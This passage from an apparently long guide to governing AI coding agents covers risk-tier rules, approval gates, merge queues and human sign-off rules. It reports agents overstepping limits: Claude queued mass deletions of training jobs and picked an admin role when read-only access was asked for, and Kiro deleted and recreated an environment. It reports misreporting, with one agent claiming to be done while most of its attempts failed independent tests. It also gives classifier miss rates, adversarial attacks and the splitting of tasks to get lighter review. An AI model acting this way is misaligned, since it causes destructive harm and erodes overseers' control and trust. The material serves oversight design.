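The model also estimates its confidence in these inputs and consults a dependency graph, a map of which pieces of software rely on which others. It then goes through the following rules in order and stops at the first one that applies:

1. A strategic task gets Tier 1.
2. A task that affects customers directly gets Tier 2.
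3. A task that affects customers indirectly and involves personal data gets Tier 2.
4. A task that affects customers indirectly and is irreversible gets Tier 2.
5. If confidence is below a set threshold, the task gets Tier 1.
6. If the dependency graph connects the task to a strategic function, the task gets Tier 1 when the connection is one step long and Tier 2 when it is longer.
7. Any other task gets Tier 3.

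Every tier requires a log of the classification, a record of how the agent produced the code, test results, security scans and monitoring records. The tiers differ in what people do and in the further evidence they leave:

| Tier | What the agent does | What a person does | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stops before writing and hands over control | Approves the approach, then reviews the evidence and authorizes deployment | Reviewer's identity, times, reasons and alterations, with a signed authorization |
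| 2 | Writes and tests alone | Approves deployment | Reviewer's identity and a signed authorization |
| 3 | Writes, tests and deploys alone | Steps in if monitoring finds a problem | Automatic deployment record |

Kang applies the model to six tasks at an imaginary bank:

| Task | Regulatory impact | Customer proximity | Reversibility | Data | Deciding rule | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the credit approval threshold | Strategic | Direct | Irreversible | Personal | Strategic task | 1 |
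| Restructure a money-laundering screening rule | Strategic | Indirect | Partial | Personal | Strategic task | 1 |
| Update the transfer screen in the mobile app | Non-strategic | Direct | Full | Business | Direct effect on customers | 2 |
| Limit how often customers' software can call the bank's | Non-strategic | Direct | Full | Business | Direct effect on customers | 2 |
| Add a field to internal logging | Non-strategic | Internal | Full | Public | No other rule applies | 3 |
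| Build an automated pipeline for a test environment | Non-strategic | Internal | Full | Public | No other rule applies | 3 |

Regulatory impact and customer proximity alone determine the tier in all six cases. Reversibility and data sensitivity can affect the tier only when a task affects customers indirectly. Even then, partial reversibility counts the same as full reversibility, and business data counts the same as public data.

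### Two broken guarantees and a repair

The printed rules of Kang's model break two guarantees that Kang claims for it: that raising any risk factor never leads to lighter oversight, and that a task is never put in too light a tier when the model's information is known to be uncertain.

The order of the rules can give a tool less oversight when it becomes riskier. For example, an internal tool that prepares files for the credit approval service is non-strategic but one step from a strategic function. The first four rules do not apply, confidence is high, and the dependency rule puts the tool in Tier 1. If the bank opens the same tool to customers, the rule on direct effects puts it in Tier 2 before the model reaches the dependency rule.

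The other guarantee fails on a new screen in the mobile app. The model records the screen as non-strategic, but with low confidence because it may trigger account opening, which would make it strategic. Low confidence should lead to Tier 1. However, the screen affects customers directly, so the model assigns it Tier 2 before checking confidence. Kang says in the proof sketch that the rules run from strictest to lightest, but the confidence rule, which gives Tier 1, comes after three rules that give Tier 2.

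The fix is to apply every rule and take the strictest result. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithm*, documentation from a vendor of access-control software, calls Kang's method "first applicable". The fix resembles a stricter method it also describes, "deny overrides", in which a single refusal outweighs any number of permissions. US federal agencies similarly use the worst of a system's three security ratings as its overall rating.

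With the repair, both the tool and the screen get Tier 1. The guarantee about rising risk also holds, because raising a factor can now only add rules or replace a rule with an equally strict one. For instance, when a task's effect on customers goes from indirect to direct, the two rules for indirect effects stop applying, but the rule for direct effects also assigns Tier 2.

The repair does not help where a rule is missing. An internal task that permanently deletes former employees' personal records still gets Tier 3 if it is unconnected to a strategic function, although Kang describes Tier 3 as being for tasks that are low in every dimension. Permanently rewriting customers' invoices gets Tier 2, the same as changing the colour of a button customers see. A firm could fix this by adding two rules. The first would give at least Tier 2 to any task that is irreversible or involves personal data,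 and the second would give Tier 1 to any irreversible task that directly affects customers.

All this puts more work in Tier 1. The Bank of Thailand, whose policy Kang uses, classifies the approval of transfers as strategic. If the transfer screen in the example connects directly to the approval service, the repaired model moves the screen from Tier 2 to Tier 1. The printed algorithm also doesn't specify which direction of dependency counts. If it includes strategic functions that rely on the changed code, the internal logging field could need Tier 1 too, because the credit service may write to that log. A bank would have to decide which connections can pass on harm, or most of its code could end up in the strictest tier.

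### The estimate of speed kept

Kang estimates that the three tiers preserve 84–97% of the speed of coding agents working without such controls, with a central figure of 91%. The estimate comes from a model, and Kang has no data from real use. In the central case, 70% of tasks are in Tier 3 and keep 98% of their speed, 20% are in Tier 2 and keep 85%, and 10% are in Tier 1 and keep 55%, which gives a weighted average of 91.1%.

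Averaging speeds in this way gives too high a result if the shares count tasks, as Kang's term "volume share" suggests. A task at 55% speed takes 1.82 times as long, and the total time for a batch of equal tasks depends on the average of these times. Recalculating from the average time gives a central figure of 88% and a range of 78–96%.

The share of tasks in each tier matters at least as much. If the repaired rules put 30% in Tier 1, 30% in Tier 2 and 40% in Tier 3, Kang's method gives 81%. A firm can find its real shares with little extra work, because Kang recommends first running the classification without acting on it and comparing the results with human judgment.

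### Moving a class of changes to another tier

A firm will want to lighten the rules for changes that keep going well. Kang allows this after 20 clean deployments in a row, provided that monitoring has found no anomalies, reviewers have rejected fewer than 5% of the changes, and the compliance function agrees.

Twenty clean deployments are weak evidence. Suppose that each deployment in the class fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 succeed is (1 − p)^20. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

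(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 14%. To show that it is no higher than 1%, the firm needs n clean deployments in a row, where 0.99^n is at most 0.05. The smallest such n is ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298.1, rounded up to 299. If one deployment fails, the firm needs 473 in total.

At Prime Video's failure rate of 5%, a class of changes would pass the 20-deployment test by luck about 36% of the time. Because the count can start again after each failure, the class would need only about 36 deployments, on average, to produce 20 clean ones in a row.

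The record should also count as a failure any bad change that a reviewer stopped under the stricter tier but that would have reached production under the lighter one. Kang's limit on rejections allows one in 21 submissions, and counting that one as a failure raises the upper bound from 14% to about 21%. Faults also take time to appear. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that only half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, so a busy class of changes could complete 20 apparently clean deployments in a day, before anyone noticed the first fault.

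If a class has 60 changes a week, the firm can collect 299 in five weeks and wait another month for late faults. Collecting that many from a class with two changes a week would take almost three years. Lighter review would save little time on such a small class, so it is better left at its current level of review unless its possible harm is low enough for the firm to accept a weaker bound.

Adams and colleagues describe Meta's version of this test. A runbook qualifies if it has caused no production incidents in 60 days, has low rates of reverts and human rejections, and has merged a minimum number of changes. They do not give the minimum, which greatly affects how strong the evidence is. A runbook that has merged 50 changes without an incident could still have a true incident rate as high as 5.8%. The largest runbooks may merge up to 2,000 changes a day, and 60 days without an incident at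 that volume would be very strong evidence that the rate is low.

Meta has also relaxed its limits over time, raising one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Changes that RADAR reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. However, RADAR was built to select safe changes, so these figures can't show that its checks are as good as human review. In Meta's 2024 data, the riskier half of changes caused 84.6% of severe incidents and the safer half caused 15.4%, so sorting alone produced a gap of more than five to one.

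Moving a class to a stricter tier should take less evidence than moving it to a looser one. Kang moves a class up immediately after an anomaly or security incident, a change in regulation, a widening of the task's scope or a new connection to a strategic function. But even a very safe class will eventually have an anomaly if it includes enough changes, so the firm should review the cause within days and return the class to its old tier if the anomaly was harmless. Otherwise, engineers will become reluctant to report anomalies.

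### Changes in the wrong tier

Kang acknowledges that the model can fail when its information is wrong but its confidence is high. The repair does not solve this, because every rule would use the same wrong information.

One likely source of misclassified changes is an out-of-date register of strategic functions. Kang recommends reviewing the register every quarter. If a bank began using a customer-loyalty score in its loan decisions just after a review, changes to the score could go through as non-strategic for almost three months. The bank can close this gap by requiring the register owner's approval for any change that connects a new service to a strategic function, and by having the owner update the register at the same time.

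Dependencies can also be missing from the graph. A graph built from the code alone may not link two programs that share a database table but never call each other. In the online shop, a monthly job might file tax returns from the same table that the rounding fix alters. Database logs record which accounts read each table, so they can reveal some of these connections. Teams should add any others they find during incident reviews.

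Splitting a large change into small ones can put every piece in a light review tier. Developers often split their work because small changes are easier to review, and an agent told to keep its pull requests small will do the same. But if each of ten pieces has a 1% chance of causing an incident, the chance that at least one of them does is almost 10%. The firm can set the tier for the whole task and apply it to every resulting pull request. It can also add up an agent's changes to the same files over a week, in case someone has split the task itself. Meta's daily limits on each runbook also restrict the total.

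A team can estimate how often these errors happen by having someone who has not seen the assigned tiers classify a random sample of changes from the lightest tier. If that person also places all 100 changes in a sample in the lightest tier, the same formula as before gives an upper limit of about 3% for the true share of misplaced changes.

Raising a change's assigned risk tier should be easier than lowering it. Any reviewer, including an agent, should be able to raise the tier immediately, since the worst result is usually a delay. Lowering the tier of a single change should follow the example firm's procedure for exceptions, and an agent should never be able to do it. Lowering the tier of a whole class of changes alters an approval rule, so it goes to the full policy board.

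## Choosing where work must stop for approval

A risk tier determines how much approval a change needs, but not when the work should stop for it. An agent's work can stop at five points: after the agent writes a plan, before it takes an individual action, before the merge, before deployment, and before all customers get the new behaviour. At each later point, the approver can see more of the result, but more work is wasted if they reject it.

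### What makes a stop a gate

Suppose the online shop sets up an approval queue for scripts its agents submit. An engineer rejects an agent's request, and the queue records the decision with a name and a time. But the program that runs the scripts never checks the queue, so the script runs anyway. An auditor who looked only at the queue would find a complete set of decisions. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calls this kind of review advisory, because it can record a rejection without preventing the action.

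A stop is a real gate if the work cannot proceed without a decision and the person deciding can change what happens next. A stop may meet only the first condition. If a company has already advertised a feature for tomorrow morning and asks an engineer to approve it at 5 p.m. today, the release will wait for the engineer's approval, but the engineer has no practical way to refuse.

Jarmak recommends testing a gate with a failure experiment. A firm can run four trials on a harmless change: reject it, leave it undecided over a weekend, edit it after approval, and switch off the approval service while the change is waiting. The gate should block the change in every trial. Products differ most in how they handle a broken service. Claude Code can have Anthropic's server check an agent's actions, and according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code denies an action if the server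 reviews the session but returns no verdict. But GitHub's required checks let a change through if a check was skipped.

### Approving the plan

At a plan gate, the approver sees the agent's description of the problem, the files it proposes to change and the tests it proposes to add. The agent has not written any code yet, and it may later depart from the plan.

A reviewer who checks the plan before the agent writes code can easily catch misunderstandings of the task. For the tax fix, an agent might plan to round the tax on each line of an invoice when the shop's tax rules require rounding the total once. Correcting the plan takes one sentence. At the merge, a reviewer might miss the mistake, because tests that contain the same misunderstanding will pass. If the reviewer did notice it, somebody would have to throw away the code and its tests.

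Stopping for approval causes little delay if someone answers quickly. But reading a five-minute plan for each of the example firm's 600 weekly changes would take 50 hours a week, or 15 minutes per engineer. Much of that time would be wasted on changes such as spelling corrections, where the plan would add nothing to the request.

People seem to use the approval gate for plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. Some of the rejected plans were probably sound but not what the user wanted, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors.

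When users approve a plan in Claude Code, they also choose how closely to supervise the work that follows. They can let the agent continue without routine prompts or approve each edit themselves. A firm that wants close supervision of payment code should therefore fix that setting in advance, rather than leave the choice to an engineer who may be in a hurry when approving the plan.

### Approving single actions

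When an approval gate comes before a single action, the approver sees one command and little of the work around it. For actions that take effect immediately, such as deleting a table or sending a file outside the company, only this gate can catch a mistake in the command before it does harm. Waiting also slows work most at this gate, because the agent is idle until someone answers. An agent that needs 50 answers and waits four minutes for each is idle for more than three hours.

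When Claude Code asked for approval before most commands and edits, users nearly always gave it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the approval rate at 93% in March, and by August the company's figure was 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading the requests.

In a controlled study that Anthropic reported in August, an outside vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of these, 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

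Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Given the same commands, the classifier blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. Both missed the remaining 110.

Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment. Engineers may be more careful with their own systems, but even if they caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

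The classifier also misses some actions it should block. In tests from March, relayed by the blog gu-log (2026), it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than it should, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier works in two stages, and adding the second blocks fewer ordinary actions by mistake but lets more leaks through. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 1.8% of the leaks, while both stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% and missed 5.7%.

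Later, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with commands designed to get past it. Anthropic strengthened it in response, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading this as the miss rate in ordinary use.

Anthropic's evidence from real work is less convincing. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another test used malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material an agent reads. None of 720 such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's recent models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without the classifier, so the test is weak evidence of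 what the classifier adds.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation, it is now the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal or VS Code, in recent versions of the software. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

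Many users had already weakened the old approval gate. As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off altogether.

For most firms, asking a person about every action isn't worth the wait. It's better to have a classifier handle routine commands, rules block the few that an agent should never run, and a person decide on a short list of actions that are hard to undo. Claude Code supports this, because its rules for blocking and for asking still apply in auto mode. An engineer who sees two prompts a week instead of two hundred is also more likely to read each one properly.

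### The merge, and what happens when it gets crowded

At the merge, the approver can see the finished code, the test results and any comments from automated reviewers, but not how the code will behave under real traffic. Faults in logic and missing tests are still easy to fix, because nobody else has built on the change. Waiting for approval is moderately disruptive, since other people keep changing the shared branch and a change that passed its tests on Monday may conflict with it by Thursday.

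An agent's report that it has finished is no basis for merging its work. Jarmak describes 1,750 attempts at 50 tasks by four models. One model submitted work every time, but only 44% of its attempts passed an independent test. The tests used for a merge gate therefore have to run where the agent can't alter them.

Two changes can also pass their tests separately but fail once they are combined. For example, one pull request might rename the function that calculates tax while another adds a page that uses the old name. A merge queue prevents this by putting approved changes in order and testing each one with the latest shared branch and the changes ahead of it in the queue.

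The difficulty is testing capacity. Steve Yegge, a programmer who runs about forty agents on an online game, gets roughly 175 commits a day. His build takes about half an hour, so a queue that runs one build at a time can test only about 48 changes a day. Testing in batches helps, but one bad change makes the whole batch fail. If 3% of changes are faulty, independently of one another, a batch of ten passes 74% of the time and a batch of 100 only 5%.

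Yegge gave up on his queue after it grew to 166 changes. He now merges 120 to 150 commits at once and has agents repair whatever breaks. In *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing*, Danjou accepts the arithmetic but objects that people can then no longer trace a failed test to the agent that wrote the change or to what it was trying to do. By then the agent has finished, so others have to work out its purpose from the code. Danjou sells merge queues, as he discloses in the article, and neither side has measured how much work the repairs take. I suspect Yegge's method suits a game better than a payroll system, where a wrong repair could go unnoticed until payday.

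Anthropic reported 30,000 merges a day for September 2026, or one every 2.9 seconds around the clock. According to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's account, a merge queue that locks the whole repository no longer works at this scale. A team of seven took five months to replace Git, the standard tool for storing code and its history, with an in-house system called Scion. The company now concentrates on automated testing between merge and deployment, and Claude fixes the conflicts that result.

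People are still involved in the merge. Second Thoughts, a newsletter that quotes Anthropic's account at length, reports that the Scion team reviews every change to its own system, checking the intent rather than each line. The engineers said their role was very often to tell Claude "no", for instance when Claude broke a basic constraint of the system. A plan gate could catch some of these errors earlier.

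Other firms do not have to copy this design. @IT reports that even within Anthropic, the team that builds Claude Code keeps a merge queue for its own repository and reruns all checks against the latest shared branch. The example firm merges about 120 changes on a working day. If it ran one half-hour build at a time, with ten changes in each, it could test at most 160 changes in eight hours, and fewer when some batches fail. It would do better to buy a second build machine than to postpone its tests until after the merge.

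If a firm moves full testing to after the merge, a merge no longer shows that a change works. The deployment gate becomes the first gate that depends on a full test.

### From deployment to all customers

An approver at the deployment gate can see the assembled product, how it ran in a test copy of production, and what else is going out at the same time. The approver can therefore catch faulty settings, conflicts between changes and the lack of a way to roll back before they affect customers. But finished changes pile up while they wait for approval and then go out in large batches, as they do with a slow change advisory board.

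The booking company ResortPass has a deployment gate that meets the first condition for a real gate. Its automated release process records each version it deploys to the test environment, and production accepts only recorded versions, so a version that someone put into the test environment by hand can't reach production. ResortPass builds the program again for production, so it tests the same source code that it ships but not the identical program. The company knowingly accepted this to avoid a large rewrite.

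Code can be deployed without being active. A feature flag is a software switch that turns a behaviour on for chosen users without a new deployment. The shop could deploy the new tax rounding on Tuesday with its flag off and turn it on for its own test orders on Wednesday. It could then start a staged release, in which a growing share of customers gets the new behaviour.

At this last gate, the approver sees error rates, complaints and invoices with unusual totals from real use. Any fault found there has already affected customers in the first stage. The rarer the fault the firm wants to find, the longer it has to wait. Suppose the shop sends 50,000 invoices a day and the new rounding is wrong on one in 1,000. With 1% of customers on the new version, it produces 500 invoices a day, and the chance that at least one is wrong on the first day is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. It takes about 3,000 invoices,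 or six days, to reach 95%. Somebody still has to notice the error, so the shop should compare the old and new totals automatically.

In August 2026, Anthropic engineers used flags heavily during a two-week effort to speed up the company's chat application. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) reports that people approved all of the 3,000+ changes, most of which Claude wrote, and that the riskiest went to employees first. The team says none caused a customer incident or a rollback. If the changes were independent, 3,000 without a failure would put the true failure rate below about 0.1% at 95% confidence, though slow faults may not have appeared yet.

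The team added nearly 200 flags and removed more than half of them by the end. Each remaining flag means maintaining two versions of some behaviour, so flags need an expiry date, just as exceptions do. They also need access control, because an agent that can change flags can release its own work to every customer without another merge or deployment.

At this stage, the shop can reverse the change by turning off the flag or rolling back to the previous version. It would still have to correct any wrong invoices it had already sent.

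### Why a merge gate does not protect production data

An agent with a production password can correct or delete old invoices directly in the database without a merge, so even careful review of its pull requests won't prevent this.

Anthropic describes a near miss from its own work. During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (small units of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. In another case, when someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control. Reviewers who check code before a merge would not have seen either action in time.

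An agent that deletes data can also delete the means of recovery. Jarmak discusses a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the main data and the recovery data. Jarmak argues that the possible damage depends on what an agent's account can do, and that a warning in the agent's instructions does not remove any of those abilities.

The shop therefore needs controls on the database itself. Agents work on copies of the data, with customers' details removed, and their accounts can't write to production. A separate account, which agents can't use, runs approved changes to the database's structure. Another account controls the backups, with a waiting period before anyone can delete them. Once a quarter, an engineer restores a backup to check that it works. If an agent has to repair production records, it writes a script, and a person reviews the list of affected records before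 the account used for structural changes runs the script.

These restrictions make some urgent repairs slower, which seems a fair price for keeping the invoices safe.

### What one engineer built instead of reading the code

Not every control has to stop the work. Davis, Amusuo and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment*, describe a 12-week project in which a software engineering professor used Claude to build a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. He inspected almost none of the code. When agents kept making the same kind of mistake, he either added a check to detect it or redesigned the system so that the mistake became impossible. The study sorts the results into ten families. The first five in this table govern the agents and the other five govern the product:

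| Family | What it does | Example from the project |
|---|---|---|
| Governance-document controls | Make written rules for agents enforceable | Checks that a task meets the written definition of "done" |
| Context and dispatch | Shape what an agent knows and which role it has | Rules for the affected files, added to the agent's instructions |
| Agent observability | Shows what agents and deployments are doing | A register of agents |
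| Resource mediators | Share a machine's capacity among agents | A queue for test runs |
| Incorporation gates | Apply stricter checks as work gets closer to production | Checks at commit, merge and deployment |
| Canonical seams | Fix the approved boundaries between parts of the product | One standard model per type of document |
| Validation and conformance | Check documents against accessibility standards | A test for corrupted files |
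| Static and dynamic analyses | Check the code by examining it and by running it | Custom code checks and automated tests |
| Provenance and attribution | Record what changed and why | A stamp naming the component that made a change |
| Repair vocabulary | Limits repairs to a fixed list | A closed set of permitted corrections |

Only the incorporation gates are gates by definition, though several other families supply the tests they depend on. Late gates also wasted time in the project, because agents that broke a rule often found out only after they had lost the context in which they wrote the code, and then had to repair it. In response, the professor selected the rules that applied to each task and gave them to the agent before it started.

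The evidence comes from one project by one expert, who also co-wrote the study and led the analysis. A second author independently classified only 10 of the 88 recorded incidents. There was no comparison project, and the researchers acknowledge that a single case can't show how common the pattern is. The controls also took a lot of work to build, with 2.75 lines of tests, documentation and tools for every line of the product. They initially missed some documents that passed the accessibility checkers but had lost part of their meaning. After users reported these, the professor wrote checks based on the accessibility standard itself.

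### A gate plan for three changes

The online shop wants to correct a misspelt word on its checkout page, fix the tax rounding, and store tax amounts with more decimal places. The last of these is a database migration, a change to the way the database stores its data. Agents write all three, and the shop sets its gates as follows:

| Gate | Text correction | Payment change | Database migration |
|---|---|---|---|
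| Plan | None | A billing engineer approves the rounding rule and example invoices | The database's owner approves the steps and the way back from each |
| Single action | Classifier only | Classifier, with work on copied invoices | Classifier, with no access to the production database |
| Merge | Tests and a colleague's approval | Tests, a colleague and the code owner | Tests on a full-size copy, a colleague and the code owner |
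| Deployment | Automatic after tests | Automatic after tests, with the flag off | A person starts each step |
| Release to all | Immediate | Test orders, then 1% of customers for six days, then everyone | The new column serves 1% of invoices, then all |
| Way back | Restore the old text | Turn off the flag and correct the affected invoices | Return to the old column while it exists |

The text correction needs a person's approval only once, which takes about a minute. Requiring approval of the plan before work starts would be more trouble than the mistake it might prevent, because anyone who spots a wrong word can have it replaced the same day.

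The payment change needs approval before the agent starts and again at the merge, because the two reviewers look for different errors. The billing engineer first checks the rule against the tax authority's guidance, and the code owner later checks that the code follows the rule. Deployment can be automatic, since the new code does nothing until someone turns on the flag. The billing engineer moves the release to its next stage only after comparing the old and new totals.

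The migration takes six steps. The shop adds a new column, has the program write each tax amount to both columns, copies the old amounts across, compares the two columns, switches the program to read the new one, and deletes the old one. During the first five steps, the old column keeps a usable copy of every amount, so the person on duty can approve each step after a short check. If the comparison finds differences, the work stops until somebody explains them.

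Deleting the old column is different because it can only be undone by restoring a backup, which would lose any orders placed since the backup was made unless someone re-enters them. The shop therefore treats the deletion as a separate change with its own approval. Before deleting the column, it waits 30 days, so that a full month's tax return has used the new one, and restores a backup on a test machine. If the database's owner is on holiday when the 30 days are over, the deletion can wait, since the shop only pays for a little extra storage in the meantime.

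## Writing the human sign-off rule

The online shop's gate plan requires the code owner to approve the payment change before the merge. The plan leaves open whether the owner may sign a change they told an agent to write, how much of the code they have to read, and whether the signature still counts after the agent pushes another edit. A sign-off rule settles these points in advance, so people don't have to negotiate them while a release is waiting.

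### Which changes need a signature, and whose

Most firms can define the rule's scope by risk tier. Half of the 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) require additional human review for high-risk changes. A rule that covers only pull requests would miss a script that rewrites old invoices or a feature flag that releases new code to every customer, so the scope should list such actions too. GitHub also recommends human review for the files that configure agents, since one altered instruction can affect agents' work in many repositories.

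A signer needs to know the code, have time to examine the change and have the power to refuse it. The EU's AI Act has similar requirements for high-risk AI systems. Organisations using them must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. *Where Accountability Lives* points out that the Act's classification doesn't put coding agents in the high-risk group, but a firm can still borrow the requirements. Seniority is a poor substitute for these criteria. A senior engineer from the mobile team may know less about tax rounding than a junior one who has spent a year on billing. The signer also needs an account that agents can't use, because an agent with a developer's login can approve changes in that developer's name.

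A second signature adds less than it seems to. Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of harmful changes. Two reviewers working independently would catch 84%, because the second catches 60% of what the first missed. If the second reads carefully only half the time because a colleague has already approved the change, the pair catches 72%. The firm gets more from two reviewers by having them check different things, as the shop does when a billing engineer checks the rounding rule and the code owner checks the code.

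### When the person who instructed the agent counts as the author

GitHub does not count the requester's approval of Copilot's work. The main reason to copy this rule is that the requester and the agent may share a mistake. For example, an engineer who asks for the wrong rounding method will receive it and think it is correct.

Somebody other than the requester has to sign, even if the requester knows the purpose of the change best and may be the only person who has followed the agent's work. Those are good reasons to have the requester review the result first.

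Reviewers can also become authors without noticing. Duma and colleagues found that many human comments on agents' pull requests are instructions to an agent. A reviewer who tells the agent to repair a failed test is still reviewing, but one who tells it to use a different rounding method has made a design decision that nobody else has checked. The rule can count anyone who decides what the software should do as an author. For changes that an agent makes on a schedule, the author is whoever set up the schedule.

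### Amazon's disputed rule for junior engineers

The best-known sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes may never have existed in the form newspapers described. The story begins with a disruption in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported a second outage that month involving Amazon's AI tools.

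Amazon confirmed one disruption in one of its 39 regions, to a service that shows customers their cloud spending. It attributed the disruption to misconfigured access controls and denied that a second event had affected AWS. In replies relayed by The Decoder, Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". After the disruption, Amazon introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

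In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for about six hours. The Financial Times obtained a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), the document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The newspaper also reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, planned to have junior and mid-level engineers get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes.

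Amazon denied to Rogelberg (2026), for *'Proceed with caution'*, that junior and mid-level engineers need such a sign-off. In Amazon's public account, the outages were unrelated to one another, only one involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the underlying fault was that its systems let a user error spread too far. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless present the sign-off rule as fact.

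Amazon may have tightened control in another way. NDTV, relaying documents obtained by Business Insider, reports a 90-day reset in which Treadwell introduced "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 critical retail systems. This could fit Amazon's denial if the extra steps applied to every change to those systems, whether or not AI was used.

If Amazon's account is right, the reported rule would not have addressed the causes of either event. A senior engineer's sign-off on code does not limit the permissions of the person running the agent, though peer review of production access at least addresses them. In March, the engineer acted on bad advice, so a rule about AI-written code might not have applied. Wharton recommends senior review for AI-assisted or AI-suggested changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers' experience, which would cover advice from a tool. If the newspaper's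 account is more accurate, and AI-assisted changes did cause a run of outages, senior review would at least have covered those changes.

Experienced engineers are more likely to know which other systems depend on the code, and managers can introduce the rule in a day. But the rule takes up a lot of senior engineers' time. Suppose that 50 of the example firm's 200 engineers are senior and the other 150 each merge three changes a week, 80% of them AI-assisted. At 20 minutes per change, the seniors would spend 120 hours a week on these sign-offs, or 2.4 hours each, not counting reviews of one another's work.

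The rule also depends on engineers to disclose that they used AI, even though doing so means a longer wait. And it exempts senior engineers, who can follow an outdated wiki as easily as anyone else.

There seems to be no public account of how the 90-day reset ended or whether outages became rarer. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, June 2026), an article on a local news site, reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers human approval of AI actions unreliable because people are inconsistent. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, October 2026) contains a memo that favors judging engineers by long-term outcomes and warns against turning counts of code changes and reviews into targets. Neither text shows whether more sign-off would have prevented the outages.

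### How closely people review agents' work

A sign-off rule assumes that the signer looks at the change, but the evidence on whether people do so is mostly indirect. Duma and colleagues studied agents' pull requests only in public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review on 61% of the pull requests. People visibly took part in reviewing 16%, and agents alone reviewed the remaining 23%.

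These figures depend on what counts as a review. The study counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody had read and silently approved it. But it counted "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me") and "thanks" as human review, in the same category as detailed criticism of the design. That category made up 65% of the 11,118 human comments on agents' pull requests. Another 28% were instructions to agents, and 7% concerned automated tests and similar tools. The researchers sorted the comments by fixed text patterns, which matched manual labels in 96.5% of 800 checked cases, so the sorting is fairly reliable. They also tried to separate real evaluation from routine remarks, but gave up because it was too difficult. They did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

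Other studies of public projects have mixed results. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison in which people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of humans', and the median pull request in every group had no line-level comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. Both results can be true if reviewers ignore many agent changes but spend longer on the ones they review. The extra rounds could also be due to worse code rather than closer reading.

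*From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a survey in which only 7% of developers said they reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-generated code in roughly the same way as others. To check agents' code, 63% said they compared the output with the requirements, 56% inspected the changed lines and 53% tried to understand the approach. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with what agents produce.

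Public repositories can't show how often these habits fail inside companies. An open-source maintainer can ignore a stranger's pull request indefinitely, while an employee who delays a colleague's work may have to explain why to a manager. Companies also discuss changes in person and in private chats, and many require an approval that public projects do not. As Manji notes, an agent is often identifiable in a public repository but may work through an employee's account in a company. Public records rarely link a merged change to an outage or a wrong invoice. A company that wants to know whether its signers catch faults has to study its own changes and incidents.

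### What the signature certifies

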